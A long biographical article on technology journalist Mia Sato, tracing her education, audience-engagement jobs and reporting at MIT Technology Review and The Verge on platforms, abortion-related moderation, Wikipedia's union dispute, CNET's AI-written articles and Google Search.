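# Mia Sato: education, career and reporting at The Verge

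## Education and first jobs in journalism, 2016 to 2021

Mia Sato is an American technology journalist and a features writer at The Verge, Vox Media's technology news site, where she mainly writes long reported stories rather than daily news. Her best-known work covers online platforms (services such as TikTok, Facebook or Etsy), Google Search, AI-written articles, influencers and online shopping.

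Sato worked in newsroom audience engagement for several years, helping stories reach readers and readers' questions and tips reach reporters. She also did some freelance writing on the side before becoming a full-time reporter during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### University of Wisconsin–Madison

Sato graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2017. *Three Questions for Mia Sato ’17*, an alumni interview from the university's journalism school, lists her degree as a BA in journalism and political science. An earlier staff page at Wisconsin Watch, the newsroom she joined as a senior, also lists Japanese among the subjects she was studying. She may have studied Japanese without completing a degree in it.

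Sato also studied poetry, according to *The Poetics of Posting*, Haley Mlotek's (2022) interview with her for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. She told Mlotek that the line break "is such a great way to learn about pacing" and that it had also taught her about narrative tension and voice. She called poetry a surprisingly good skill for a journalist. When UW–Madison SJMC asked what the school brought to mind, she recalled crying in the media lab while trying to learn the page-layout program Adobe InDesign for a course called J202.

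As a student, she was editor-in-chief of *Emmie*, the university's student-run music magazine. Before the newsroom job in her last year, she had worked as a communications specialist at Wisconsin's Equity & Inclusion Laboratory and had bylines in *The Post Crescent*, *Fox Cities Magazine* and *Madison365*.

In September 2016 she started at the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism, the nonprofit behind Wisconsin Watch. She was a public engagement and marketing intern there, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. One of her tasks was to ask the public to write to her about "news deserts" in Wisconsin. The term usually refers to places that have lost their local newspaper. The appeal on her Wisconsin Watch page used a wider definition that included socioeconomic groups as well as places, and it listed a lack of coverage of particular topics as a cause alongside closures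 and downsizing. By that definition, a city with a daily paper could contain a news desert if the paper never wrote about some of its residents.

### Engagement editor in Chicago and at The Markup

Her next known job was engagement editor at the Better Government Association, a watchdog organization in Chicago. According to The Markup, where she worked afterward, she led the association's engagement efforts and its "audience-driven reporting", which starts from what readers ask or report.

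Engagement editors spend much of their week distributing their newsroom's work. In *The journalist cracking the TikTok code*, an interview for the newsletter *Embedded*, Sato told Kate Lindsay that she ran social media channels for nonprofit newsrooms, started their Instagram accounts and thought about how readers would find their work. The other part of the job is bringing information from the audience to the newsroom, as with the appeal about news deserts.

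Sato was audience engagement editor at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates how technology companies and their software affect people. According to The Markup, she worked to get stories to the people the reporting most affected, with particular attention to marginalized communities, and to give readers ways to inform the reporting. Those people could be hard to reach. For example, one Markup investigation into error-ridden background reports on rental applicants mattered most to renters whom landlords had turned down, few of whom would have regularly visited a specialist technology site.

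That investigation is one of eight listed under Sato's name on her staff page. Others concern:

- the share of Google's first page of search results that went to Google's own products
- Google's sorting of presidential candidates' emails in the 2020 campaign
- an Allstate algorithm for pricing insurance
- trackers hidden in website tools

The newsroom's page credits Sato only with audience work on the items it lists, not with the reporting or data analysis. She left the newsroom in November 2020.

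Sato has since argued that the experience makes for better reporters. "I think every reporter should run a social media account for a newsroom" at least once in their life, she told Mlotek. In her view, reporters who have to read the comments ask different questions in their reporting and learn practical things, such as where each platform cuts off a headline. A truncated headline can change the meaning of a story before anyone clicks on it. She told Lindsay that after spending so much time on how the platforms work for users, she became interested in the industry behind them and the decisions of the people in charge.

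### Freelance writing

She was already writing about that subject in her own time. The Verge dates her work on technology platforms and communities to 2019, and lists freelance stories on knitters' activism online and on teenagers who ran businesses in Instagram comment sections. Her work also appeared in *The New Republic*, *The Appeal* and *Chicago Magazine*. For Tone Madison, a publication in her university city, she wrote essays on subjects outside technology. One was about the city's "Forward" statue and the land that statues occupy. Another was about a crowdfunding campaign to save a downtown bar, the Plaza Tavern, and how each donor had a slightly different idea of the place they were trying to save.

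The Verge published Sato's freelance feature *Dial Up!* on November 22, 2019, two years before she joined the staff, as part of a series on pirate radio. It described a network of radio shows that the Hmong, an ethnic minority from Southeast Asia, run in the United States over free conference-call software (Sato, 2019). Most Hmong refugees in the US arrived from Laos in the 1980s, after the American military had trained Hmong fighters for what became known as the Secret War.

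An owner sets up a phone line, spreads the number by word of mouth or through Facebook groups, and recruits volunteer hosts, called DJs, to fill each hour with folk songs, news, cooking or business advice. Listeners dial in and press a button if they want to speak, and the DJ unmutes them in turn. They need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection. The lines began to appear in the mid- to late 2000s, when phone companies were introducing unlimited calling. All the shows are in Hmong, which matters especially to older listeners because only 40 percent of foreign-born Hmong Americans were proficient in English in 2015, and Hmong had no written form until the 1950s.

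*Mobile Phones as Participatory Radio* (Lopez, 2016) had already given an academic account of the phenomenon. Lori Kido Lopez, who taught at Sato's old university, is the feature's main expert, and she told Sato that she routinely came across lines with 500 to 1,000 callers at once. Sato also reported on the people who keep the lines going. An owner in South Carolina who broadcasts as Miss Lee had recruited 22 hosts in three months for a line that drew about 40 listeners at its peak. Aaron Seelye, a telecommunications entrepreneur near Seattle, had set up dozens of lines for Hmong clients and estimated that perhaps one in ten was still running six months later.

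The feature is affectionate but also covers the medium's faults. Some health shows told listeners to buy a particular drug to cure their disease, and some financial shows warned them against using American banks. Pa Der Vang, a professor of social work, hosted a program on education. One caller mocked her for being an educated woman, and the next asked her to mentor their daughters. She gave up the program after eight months. No directory of the lines exists, and the feature's figure for their decline, from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, is Miss Lee's own estimate. Sato, who told readers that she does not understand Hmong, relied on her interviewees' accounts of what was broadcast.

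The structure of the piece gives some idea of what Sato took from poetry. She opens with callers weeping for their parents on Mother's Day and Father's Day, years after the war, and with a listener, Mee Vang, who remembers the crying. At the end she returns to Vang, who has stopped hosting and begun filming cooking videos for YouTube, and closes with the greeting Vang used to start her show.

### Reporting on pandemic technology, 2020 to 2021

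Sato told Lindsay that she had an "epiphany moment" during COVID, when she realized that she just wanted to write and report full time. By her own account, she has been a full-time reporter since 2020.

Her first such job was at *MIT Technology Review*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine, on its Pandemic Technology Project. The project covered the technologies that governments and companies were using against COVID-19. It grew out of the Covid Tracing Tracker, a database of contact tracing apps, which warn users when they have been near someone infected. MIT Technology Review's *Reporter, Pandemic Technology Project* (2020), a job advertisement from late October, was for a single part-time reporter on a three-month contract. Sato left The Markup the following month and took the same job title, so she probably filled this post. If so, she gave up an editor's job for a short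 contract, though she was still on the project a year later.

Sato described the beat to UW–Madison SJMC in 2021. She had spent the first part of the pandemic in New York, where she constantly heard ambulance sirens and felt helpless. Reporting helped her resist apathy when, she said, the flow of news made it easy to go numb. She advised students to "treat sources like people and be honest when you fall short", to be open to being wrong, and not to worry if the path felt convoluted, and said she was still searching too.

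In an early story that used the project's database, *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data*, Sato (2021) reported on January 5 that police in Singapore could use the country's contact tracing records in criminal investigations. When the government launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020, it promised in the privacy policy that the data would be used only to trace people who might have been exposed to the virus. Officials now explained that Singapore's criminal procedure law gave police access to any data, including contact tracing data, and they had amended the privacy policy the day before the story appeared.

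The piece is short and valuable mostly for its context. Nearly 80 percent of Singapore's 5.7 million residents used the system, and the government had only recently made participation mandatory, so people who had joined on the original promise could no longer easily leave. Singapore had also rejected the more decentralized design from Apple and Google because its officials wanted more detailed information about infections. Sato also described two other cases. German police had angered restaurant owners and customers by using restaurants' contact tracing records to find witnesses, while New York State had just barred police and immigration authorities from accessing such data.

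Her May 24, 2021, story on Dr. B took much more reporting. In early 2021 vaccine doses were scarce, yet clinics were throwing some away because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines spoil within hours once out of ultra-cold storage. Cyrus Massoumi, the founder of the medical booking company Zocdoc, created Dr. B to match spare doses with people willing to come at short notice. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *With 2.5M signups, vaccine waitlist service Dr. B is silent*, which summarizes her findings, users entered their name, ZIP code, birth date, contact details, type of work and medical conditions. The service promised to text them when a dose turned up nearby and give them 15 minutes to claim it. About 2.5 million people signed up.

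Sato tried to find out how many people had been vaccinated through the waitlist service Dr. B. She phoned and messaged people who had registered, and searched online forums and neighborhood groups across the country. Pixel Envy's *Vaccine Waitlist Service ‘Dr. B’ Is Not Legally Obligated* quotes her report that "after weeks of looking" she could not identify one person who had. Dozens told her that the company's message came long after they had found a shot elsewhere, and many others had heard nothing since registering. The moderator of a New York Facebook group for COVID information, which had nearly 10,000 members, had not come across anyone vaccinated through the service either.

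This kind of search cannot prove that Dr. B never delivered a dose, since people who got a shot had little reason to discuss the service in a forum weeks later. The company could have settled the matter but did not. Massoumi told Sato that it had around 600 vaccination partners in 37 states, but the company would not name the partners or the states, and after repeated requests it still gave her no count of vaccinations or any other measure of success. Fox Business' *Dr. B's COVID vaccine dose progress, plans for user data* reported the company's explanation that it had sent more than 1.1 million notifications but did not track shots, to protect users' privacy. Fox Business also reported 2.4 million sign-ups, so more than half of the people on the list had received no notification, which fits what people told Sato.

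Sato was also concerned about users' data. Because Dr. B provided no medical care, it was not covered by HIPAA, the American law that protects health records held by doctors and insurers. Users had only the company's privacy policy to rely on. Massoumi told her that Dr. B never sold or rented data or shared it "inappropriately", and that users could delete theirs at any time. Sato did not reach a conclusion about the company's purpose. Pixel Envy more bluntly suggested that Dr. B was either a temporary venture gathering information for later use or a genuine service with no record of success.

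Two days before Sato's story came out, Salon had also asked, in *The curious case of Dr. B* (2021), what had become of the service and its users' data. Sato stayed with the Pandemic Technology Project until November 2021, when she moved to The Verge, which had published her feature on Hmong radio. Chris Roush announced the move in *The Verge hires Sato to cover tech companies and platforms* (2021).

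## Joining The Verge and reporting on social platforms

The Verge hired Sato to cover technology companies and their platforms. Roush reported the hire on November 19, 2021, and Sato started the following Monday. Kevin Nguyen later headed the features group she joined. He had worked with her on the Hmong radio feature, according to Thomas (2020) in *Q+A*.

A year into the job, Sato told Mlotek that she covered whether and how platforms meet their users' needs, and what people do with the platforms they are given. She reported on how propaganda about the war in Ukraine spread on TikTok. She also contributed to The Verge's coverage of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which was a finalist for a technology reporting prize together with the newsletter Platformer's coverage, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Elon Musk takes over Twitter*.

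### Job titles and awards

In mid-2024 Sato's author page at The Verge, *Mia Sato*, gave her title as "Platforms & Communities Reporter". By December 2025 the page had changed to "Features Writer", while the site's masthead listed her as one of three senior reporters in the features group. She also called herself a senior reporter when she spoke to Lindsay. The two titles probably describe the same job, one by the kind of work and the other by rank. An older, undated masthead, The Verge's *About Us*, lists her as a reporter in the features group, so she was promoted to senior reporter at some point.

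Sato probably became a features writer between mid-2024 and April 2025, when Roush (2025), in *STAT News, Sato of The Verge recognized by ASME*, called her a feature writer. Her author page at The Verge still listed her as "Features Writer" in June 2026, the latest dated evidence of her post. By then she was covering much more than platforms. In December 2025, for example, she spent a week at a New York court for hearings in the Luigi Mangione murder case and wrote about the crowd of supporters and reporters there.

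Roush's article was about the 2025 ASME NEXT Awards for Journalists Under 30, which the American Society of Magazine Editors gives to people early in their careers. Sato was one of five winners, and Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor in chief, nominated her. The society's *ASME NEXT Awards for Journalists Under 30* (2025) highlights her feature on feuding Amazon influencers and her reporting on AI at a technology publisher, evidently CNET.

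### Offers of lodging after Roe v. Wade

On June 24, 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, ending the constitutional right to abortion. People in states where abortion remained legal began offering their spare rooms to patients who would have to travel. One tweet promising a free bed in Portland with no questions asked got more than 150,000 likes.

Sato noticed that none of these posts came from the organizations that had been arranging travel and lodging for abortion patients for years. She told Mlotek that she starts many stories by asking what already exists, so she asked those organizations what they thought of the offers. The Verge published the resulting story, *On a post-Roe v. Wade internet, unvetted abortion support is going viral*, on July 1.

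The organizations were worried. Jade, who coordinated volunteers at the Northwest Abortion Access Fund, said the fund vetted hosts with an intake form, a phone screening and training. Staff also walked through each home to check who else had access to it, whether a patient would have privacy and how easily someone could get around after a procedure. The fund had paused even these stays during the pandemic.

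A stranger's post on Twitter came with none of those checks. An opponent of abortion could pose as a host and try to talk a patient out of the procedure, or worse. Hosts took risks too, because a public offer could help hostile strangers find their address, and a Texas law let private citizens sue people who helped someone get an abortion.

Marisa Falcon, who ran Apiary for Practical Support, had a more basic objection. Her organization trains and supports groups that help patients with travel, lodging and childcare. "What clients want and need, by and large, is a private hotel room," she told Sato, and many groups had deliberately moved away from housing patients in volunteers' homes. Falcon and Jade both said organizations mostly needed money and patience. Sato told Mlotek that Falcon's point about hotels had challenged her own assumptions and that the rest of the story came together after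 that.

She also wanted to interview someone making the offers, so she watched what people did after they posted. Some never replied to the comments, and she guessed that they would have little more to say. Janie Harvey Garner, a nurse, was very active in Volunteer Aunties, the Facebook group she had started on the day of the ruling. It had about 3,500 members within a week, many from another group Garner moderated for healthcare workers.

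Harvey Garner's approach was more cautious than that of the viral posts. She wanted to send volunteers to existing organizations rather than match them with patients herself. But new members only had to answer a few screening questions, and she was "quite sure" that some of the first 1,000 opposed abortion.

The story includes no patients and no case of a viral offer that led to harm. Its account of what patients want comes from people who run support organizations, who had an interest in steering donations to their own field. But they also dealt with patients regularly, unlike most of the people posting offers. Jade's list of checks is useful even to a reader who doubts the rest, because it shows how much work goes into a safe stay.

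### Meta's removal of posts about abortion pills

Three days before the lodging story, Sato had reported on how Meta was treating posts that offered to mail abortion pills. Motherboard had found that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was taking them down. An Associated Press reporter then posted such an offer on Facebook, which removed it within a minute and put a warning on the account. When the reporter replaced the pills with "a gun" and then with "weed", both posts stayed up, according to the AP story published by WHYY, *Instagram and Facebook remove posts offering abortion pills*.

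For *Facebook and Instagram will remove posts offering abortion pills*, published on June 28, Sato repeated part of the test and credited both outlets. Facebook flagged her offer of pills within two minutes but did not immediately remove her offer of cannabis.

The same section of Meta's rules banned users from selling or giving away pharmaceuticals, firearms and marijuana, so the wording of the rule could not explain the difference. American law did not obviously explain it either, since marijuana was illegal under federal law, while patients could legally receive abortion pills by mail after an online consultation with a certified prescriber.

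Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, wrote on Twitter that users could not "buy, sell, trade, gift, request or donate" pharmaceuticals but could post about how to afford and obtain prescription medication. He added that the company was correcting some "incorrect enforcement". Meta did not explain to the AP why it had treated pills differently from guns and cannabis, and it did not immediately answer Sato's questions about this.

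A handful of test posts is too few to show how often Facebook removed offers of abortion pills or cannabis. The posts are decent evidence that Facebook was catching offers of pills faster, but not of why. A software filter that happened to recognize the phrase "abortion pills" would have produced the same result as a decision to single out abortion. In her article, Sato claims only that her cannabis post was not removed immediately. She was less careful when she told Mlotek that such a post does not get taken down.

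In August 2022 Facebook removed a Planned Parenthood of Michigan post that explained what a medication abortion is and linked to an article about online providers. Meta's rules seemed to allow the post, since abortion pills were legal in Michigan and Stone had said users could share this kind of information. The Michigan Advance first reported the removal. Sato then reported, in *Facebook removed a Planned Parenthood post sharing information about abortion pills*, that Rachel Hamrick, another Meta spokesperson, said the company had removed the post by mistake and had restored it. Sato was not satisfied with the explanation, telling Mlotek that it was an error, "whatever that means".

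### How she explains platforms

Sato believes users think too little about how platforms make money, partly because most platforms are free. She told Mlotek that people who know something about a company's finances can start to ask why it has added a feature or changed direction. While reporting the abortion stories, she was reading *Uncanny Valley*, Anna Wiener's memoir of working in the technology industry, and found it helpful to think of platforms simply as companies. When they do something that nobody seems to want, she said, the explanation is "only related to profit" and to making sure the company still exists in ten years.

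Facebook was her main example. Young people were not joining, so Meta was imitating TikTok, where users mostly watch strangers' videos that an algorithm recommends. But people who wanted to help abortion patients still turned to Facebook groups to organize. Sato said that users tend to treat a platform as whatever they believe it to be, which is not always safe. For instance, she doubted that all volunteers would know Facebook could see any messages that weren't end-to-end encrypted.

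Revenue is a good explanation for product changes, such as Facebook's turn toward short videos, but a weaker one for the removals of abortion posts. Sato's stories don't connect the removals to revenue, and legal caution or clumsy software would explain them just as well.

Sato learned what companies tell their own staff from Alex Heath, a colleague at The Verge who obtained internal documents and transcripts of meetings. She told Mlotek that Meta had discouraged employees from discussing abortion on internal forums while promising to help them get access to it.

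She told Lindsay that she makes a similar calculation about her own posts, asking herself what "free work for different tech platforms" she is willing to do. She left X, formerly Twitter, because it throttled links and charged for visibility. She kept using Bluesky, where a post takes her seconds and readers click through. She spends at most 30 minutes on a TikTok video about one of her stories.

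Another reason she used TikTok was that influencers were making videos out of her articles, sometimes with factual errors, and she wanted to represent her reporting herself. She does not accept sponsorships or earn anything from her own videos, though some have had millions of views. As she did in her engagement jobs, she reads the comments for clues to what interests people, which can shape later stories.

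### Wikipedia editors and the Wikimedia Foundation

Wikipedia has no advertising or shareholders, but it depends on free work even more than a commercial platform does, because volunteers write and maintain it. On May 20, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, said it was disbanding its Community Tech team of five engineers and a manager. The team built tools that editors had requested on a public wishlist, such as plagiarism detectors and a dark mode. The foundation argued that a central team caused bottlenecks and that several teams should share the work. Staff had recently announced plans to form a union, and some editors suspected that the foundation was trying to weaken it.

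Sato's report *Hundreds of prolific Wikipedia editors are threatening to go on strike*, published on May 29, centers on a petition by Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, a volunteer editor. More than 700 editors, who had made nearly 10 million edits between them, had signed it, pledging to take collective action, which could include a strike, if the union Wiki Workers United asked them to. The headline is a little stronger than the pledge. Sato explains later in the report that a strike was unlikely unless the union called one, and that there was no timeline for that.

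The best part of the report is its account of what a strike by unpaid editors would involve. Under Kelly's proposal, they would stop all work except removing the worst abuse, such as harassment, personal information and fabricated claims about living people. Ordinary vandalism and spam would stay up. Femke Nijsse, another editor, expected articles to go out of date quickly and some breaking news to get no article. Errors could also spread, since Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT draw on Wikipedia. Editors also discussed a milder measure, blocking the banners that ask readers to donate to the foundation.

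Nadee Gunasena, the foundation's chief of staff, replied by email that the restructuring followed internal assessments going back to September 2025. She denied that the foundation had terminated anyone for union activity. She wrote that it would look for other roles for the six employees and, the following month, lay off those it could not place. The report's opening was therefore premature in describing the team as already laid off. Gunasena also promised to negotiate in good faith if a majority of eligible staff voted for a union.

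Sato did not establish whether the union had anything to do with the decision. Wiki Workers United declined an interview, and the former employees she quotes talk mainly about the damage to Wikipedia. Gunasena's date would put the first assessments months before the staff's announcement, but that does not rule out a connection, because employees had been discussing a union for about a decade. In July, KQED reported the petition's claim that the team consisted largely of union members, which makes the suspicion easier to understand but does not prove it. Editors and management agreed that the wishlist was not working. Nijsse told Sato that it had been broken for two or three years and that the foundation had responded by firing the people who kept it going.

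In July, after 70 percent of eligible US employees had signed union cards, staff asked the Wikimedia Foundation to recognize their union. The foundation declined on July 27, days after its annual Wikimania conference, and insisted on a formal election, according to 404 Media's *Wikimedia Will Not Voluntarily Recognize Union a Supermajority of Its Workers Want*. The vote count on September 3 showed that US staff had voted 158 to 14 to unionize, with 172 of 213 eligible employees taking part (Wiki Workers United, 2026). By then, more than 2,000 volunteers and supporters had signed petitions for the workers, according to the Communications Workers of America's *Wikimedia Foundation Workers Overwhelmingly Vote to Form Union with CWA*.

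In *Over 200 Employees at SF-Based Wikimedia Foundation Vote to Unionize*, Maxwell (2026) calls the end of Community Tech a major turning point in the campaign and cites Sato's report for the editors' reaction and Gunasena's denial. The main grievance was how management handled hiring, firing and reorganization; pay mattered less. The new union still had to negotiate a contract.

Staff in the United Kingdom were separately seeking union recognition. In October, their dispute over which employees the union would represent went to the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such cases. The committee scheduled a hearing for October 29 and expected to decide by November 20, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

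## Reporting on AI-written articles and Google Search

Many websites depend on Google for readers, and several of Sato's best-known stories are about how publishers try to attract traffic from it. The usual method is search engine optimization (SEO), which means writing and designing a web page to rank higher in search results.

### CNET's AI-written articles

In November 2022 the technology news site CNET began publishing AI-written articles on personal finance under the byline "CNET Money Staff". CNET did not announce this, and readers had to click on the byline to learn that software had drafted the articles. Gael Breton, an online marketer, pointed them out in a tweet on January 11, 2023. Frank Landymore of Futurism, another technology site, wrote the first news report, which Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* quotes.

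Sato and her colleague James Vincent followed with *Inside CNET's AI-powered SEO money machine*, which The Verge published on January 19. They credited Futurism with the discovery and interviewed current and former CNET employees, who spoke anonymously and often didn't know how the articles had come about. Management had told staff in the fall that AI would write some articles, but by then several had already appeared on sister sites. "It just sort of showed up," one employee said. Even people who knew about the software couldn't always tell its articles from their colleagues' work. A former employee said this was partly because the human writers on the Money team sometimes "write like they're bots, too".

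CNET had also used automation before the new byline appeared. A former employee said the company had used a program called Wordsmith for at least a year and a half, and that staff called it "Mortgotron" because it helped produce stories on mortgage rates. The Associated Press announced in 2014 that it would use Wordsmith for short reports on company earnings. Sato and Vincent discuss Wordsmith alongside newer language models. They could not establish which program had drafted the Money Staff articles because CNET's owner, Red Ventures, refused to answer questions about its tools.

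The most serious allegation came from Rae Hodge, a senior editor, in a farewell email to hundreds of colleagues. She wrote that subscribers to a cybersecurity newsletter were getting unlabeled AI-written material with errors that "could cause direct harm to readers". The story gives no example of such an error.

Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor in chief, called the articles "an experiment". She said there were 75 and that a human had edited and fact-checked each one before publication, according to The Shortcut's *CNET comes clean about its use of AI writers*. Staff had heard a different justification, that the software would handle "dull SEO-friendly topics" and leave them more time for thoughtful work.

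Despite the claim about fact-checking, editors had missed errors in more than half of the articles. Futurism found one that said a $10,000 deposit at 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when the right answer is $300. CNET paused the project and reviewed what it had published. On January 25, Sato and Emma Roth reported that CNET had corrected 41 of the 77 articles published by then, though some of the corrections were minor. DeepLearning.AI's *CNET pauses its practice of writing news articles with AI* also mentions instances of possible plagiarism.

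### How the articles made money

Sato and Vincent's main contribution was to explain why a technology site was writing about mortgages at all. Red Ventures, a company backed by private equity, had bought CNET in 2020. It also owned Bankrate, CreditCards.com and The Points Guy, and it earned money from their articles in four steps:

1. It picked a "high-intent" search, one that suggests someone is about to borrow or spend money.
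2. It published an article designed to rank highly in Google for that search.
3. A reader arrived from Google and clicked an affiliate link, which earns the publisher a commission on any resulting purchase or sign-up.
4. The reader applied for a credit card or loan, and the lender paid the commission.

Industry websites estimated the commission for one credit card at about $250, and a 2021 *New York Times* article put it at up to $900. At $250, 100 new cardholders would bring in $25,000 regardless of the quality of the article that attracted them, so producing the article more cheaply increases the profit. Cheap text also makes it worthwhile to answer questions that too few people search for to justify paying a writer.

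The reasoning is sound, but the story has no figures for what CNET's AI-written articles cost or earned. The closest it has is a claim on the LinkedIn profile of Kevin Hughes, who ran AI content for Red Ventures' education sites, that such content was "generating millions of dollars in revenue". This may be exaggerated, since people use LinkedIn to promote themselves.

Some readers thought the business model was worse than the AI. Pixel Envy dismissed the articles as bland filler but objected more to a news site presenting financial articles as advice when it had designed them to earn commissions. A former CNET employee likewise told The Verge that after several rounds of layoffs in 2022, everyone there was "more afraid of Red Ventures than they are of AI".

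### What became of CNET

On March 2, 2023, Sato reported another round of layoffs at CNET in *CNET is doing big layoffs*. The full headline places the cuts "just weeks after AI-generated stories came to light", which suggests the two are connected. The timing is weak evidence for that, since Red Ventures had been cutting jobs before the AI-written articles became public.

Starting that July, CNET deleted thousands of old articles. Gizmodo broke the story in August, and Sato credited it in her own report. CNET had told staff in a memo that removing stale pages "sends a signal to Google that says CNET is fresh". Before deleting an article, it considered the article's age, length, traffic and historical significance, and how often Google's software visited the page. It also sent a copy to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Within a year, CNET had added AI-written articles and removed old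 ones to do better in Google Search.

CBS bought CNET for $1.8 billion in 2008 and sold it to Red Ventures for $500 million in 2020. In August 2024, Red Ventures sold it to Ziff Davis, the owner of PCMag and Mashable, for just over $100 million, according to Axios' *Red Ventures sells CNET to Ziff Davis* (2024).

Sato kept covering CNET under its new owner, Ziff Davis, and reported in July 2025 that the company was laying off 23 people, or 15 percent of its unionized workforce, in *Layoffs hit CNET as its parent company goes on a buying spree*. Nineteen of them worked at CNET, and the cuts affected its finance coverage and copy desk, according to Roush's *Layoffs hit Ziff Davis publications* (2025). In February 2026, more than 80 percent of the union backed a vote of no confidence in Kate Gutman, the executive who runs Ziff Davis's technology sites, according to NewsGuild of New York's *Ziff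 Davis Creators Guild to Company Exec Kate Gutman* (2026).

### "The Perfect Webpage"

CNET was an extreme case of publishing for Google Search, and in January 2024 Sato published *The Perfect Webpage*, a feature on how ordinary websites do it. She had previously done audience work on The Markup's investigation of Google's search results. Longreads' *the perfect webpage* (2024) describes how the feature combines reported text with animations by Richard Parry that take the reader through building an invented website about pet lizards. Longreads thought the feature would tell SEO professionals little new but explained Google's "homogenizing force" well to everyone else.

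The lizard site is a good device because its owner needs no bad motives. Suppose that the owner simply wants people who keep lizards to find the site:

- Google favors pages that load fast and don't shift around, so the giant logo and custom fonts go.
- Google uses subheadings to work out what a page is about, so the article gets a table of contents and headings phrased as questions people type into the search box.
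- There is little point in writing about something nobody searches for, so search volume starts to decide which lizard articles exist.
- Google's guidelines emphasize experience and expertise, so the author's biography gets longer.

Each change is reasonable, and some help readers. But thousands of other site owners are making the same changes for the same reason, so the sites come to look and read alike.

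*How Google perfected the web* describes people who changed their websites, or planned to, to suit Google. Valerie Stimac Bailey, a professional blogger, redesigned her websites after Google introduced a new measure of "page experience" in 2021. She found the new design "sterile", and all eight of her current sites look nearly identical. Catherine Cusick, who runs a help guide for self-employed people, planned to make one page for humans and another, a directory, to satisfy Google's software. Sean Bromilow, a Canadian food writer, added questions such as "Are cucamelons a GMO?" to a page because Google had begun displaying similar ones.

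Bromilow also provides the clearest evidence that Google changes what people write as well as how they lay it out. He explained on his own site that he uses the American spelling "savory" because more people search for it. The rest of the case depends on a few interviews. Sato does not measure how similar websites have become, and Google is not the only possible cause. For instance, Stimac Bailey's new design came from one of many templates that advertising companies such as Mediavine had built to meet Google's standards.

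Sato also tested Semrush, an SEO tool reportedly used by 10 million people, on one of her own published stories, which was about local businesses with names such as "Thai Food Near Me". The tool flagged dozens of sentences as confusing and a six-sentence paragraph as too long. It also recommended a longer headline and rated words such as "invariably" and "notoriety" as too complex.

Sato kept rewriting the story until the warnings went away, limiting each sentence to one thought and swapping in suggested keywords. The result, she wrote, "feels like an AI summary of my story". The exercise is a funny and convincing demonstration of what Semrush recommends, but it can't show that Google would have ranked the duller version higher.

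### Google's reply

Before publication, Google spokesperson Jennifer Kutz told Sato that many sites do well "without undertaking extensive SEO efforts". She would not comment on particular tactics, saying detailed guidance might distract people from writing for readers.

Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, was blunter. In the feature, Sato had described his standard advice, to make great content for people, as "simple, almost quaint". On January 8, 2024, he borrowed the phrase to tell her on X that part of the article was wrong. He objected to a caption that said readers might not check authors' credentials, "but we know Google does". *コンテンツ著者の署名をランキング要因には使っていない、Googleが否定* (Suzuki, 2024), a Japanese blog post about the exchange, reproduces the caption. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Sullivan said that Google does not check credentials for its general rankings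 and that bylines "don't help you rank better".

Two days later he argued that there is no formula for a perfect page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024) quotes him as saying that SEO tools often base their advice on averages, although completely different pages can succeed. He mentioned news articles as a source of bad advice without naming The Verge, but the timing suggests that he had Sato's in mind. He had been making this case since at least 2000, when he wrote an article called *In Pursuit of the Perfect Page* as a journalist.

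Sullivan was right that the article cited no evidence for the caption. His correction does less to weaken Sato's larger argument, which is about what people do to please Google. The Verge had lengthened its bylines, and she told readers they could "thank Google for that". Even if the change did nothing for the site's ranking, Google had still influenced the page. Google's guidance also strongly encourages accurate bylines where readers might expect them, and Sullivan said that publications with bylines may have other qualities that its ranking systems reward. A nervous publisher could easily conclude from this that bylines help with ranking.

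### AI answers above the links

The last part of the feature covers Google's Search Generative Experience, an opt-in trial that placed AI-written answers above the usual links. Google has since made such answers a regular part of search as AI Overviews. When Kai Ryssdal asked Sato about the trial in Marketplace's *Google Search may be the most powerful arbiter of internet content*, she replied, "If that stays there, why would anyone scroll down?" She called trying to outsmart the robot "a fool's errand" and expected publishers to start optimizing for the AI answers and end up with the same problems in a few years.

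These are the clearest views on AI that Sato has given as her own. The CNET story mostly reports other people's experience, although she and Vincent wrote that no private equity company could "resist this temptation" to produce cheap text. She gives no view on wider AI risks, such as losing control of advanced systems, in the interview or these stories.

Figures from 2026 are consistent with what she feared. Publishers' traffic from Google Search was down 40 percent from a year earlier, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). On November 6, Vivek Shah, the chief executive of CNET's owner, Ziff Davis, told analysts that unpaid Google referrals to its sites had fallen about 37 percent in the third quarter, after a fall of about 23 percent a year earlier. The two drops together would leave the company with roughly half the Google traffic it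 had two years before. "We're not planning on a search recovery," he said. The company expected to cut its headcount by 10 percent by the end of the year.

Shah added that Ziff Davis material had appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the number of clicks the company received from Google Search. Rijo (2026), in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*, cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. Ordinary search results also get many more views than clicks, so the ratio alone can't show how many readers the AI answers kept away.

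It is also hard to say how much of the wider decline is due to AI. The research company SparkToro found that visits to the top million websites fell 12 percent between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while the number of people online rose 24 percent. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) lists AI answers as one possible cause, along with apps, unusually high traffic during the pandemic and a revised count of users.

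Some publishers have escaped the decline. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites gained visits in October 2026, with *The New York Times* up 11 percent. That fits the advice of Jessie Willms and Shelby Blackley, two newsroom SEO editors in Sato's feature, to focus on readers who come directly to a site. Southern reports that publishers' direct traffic grew as their search traffic fell.

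### The AI dispute at The New York Times

In May 2026, Sato covered a dispute over AI at the *Times*. The Tech Guild, a union of about 700 engineers, designers, data analysts and other technology staff, accused the company of using AI tools to monitor its members in breach of their contract. On May 21 the union filed two grievances under the contract and a separate charge that the company had broken labor law by withholding information.

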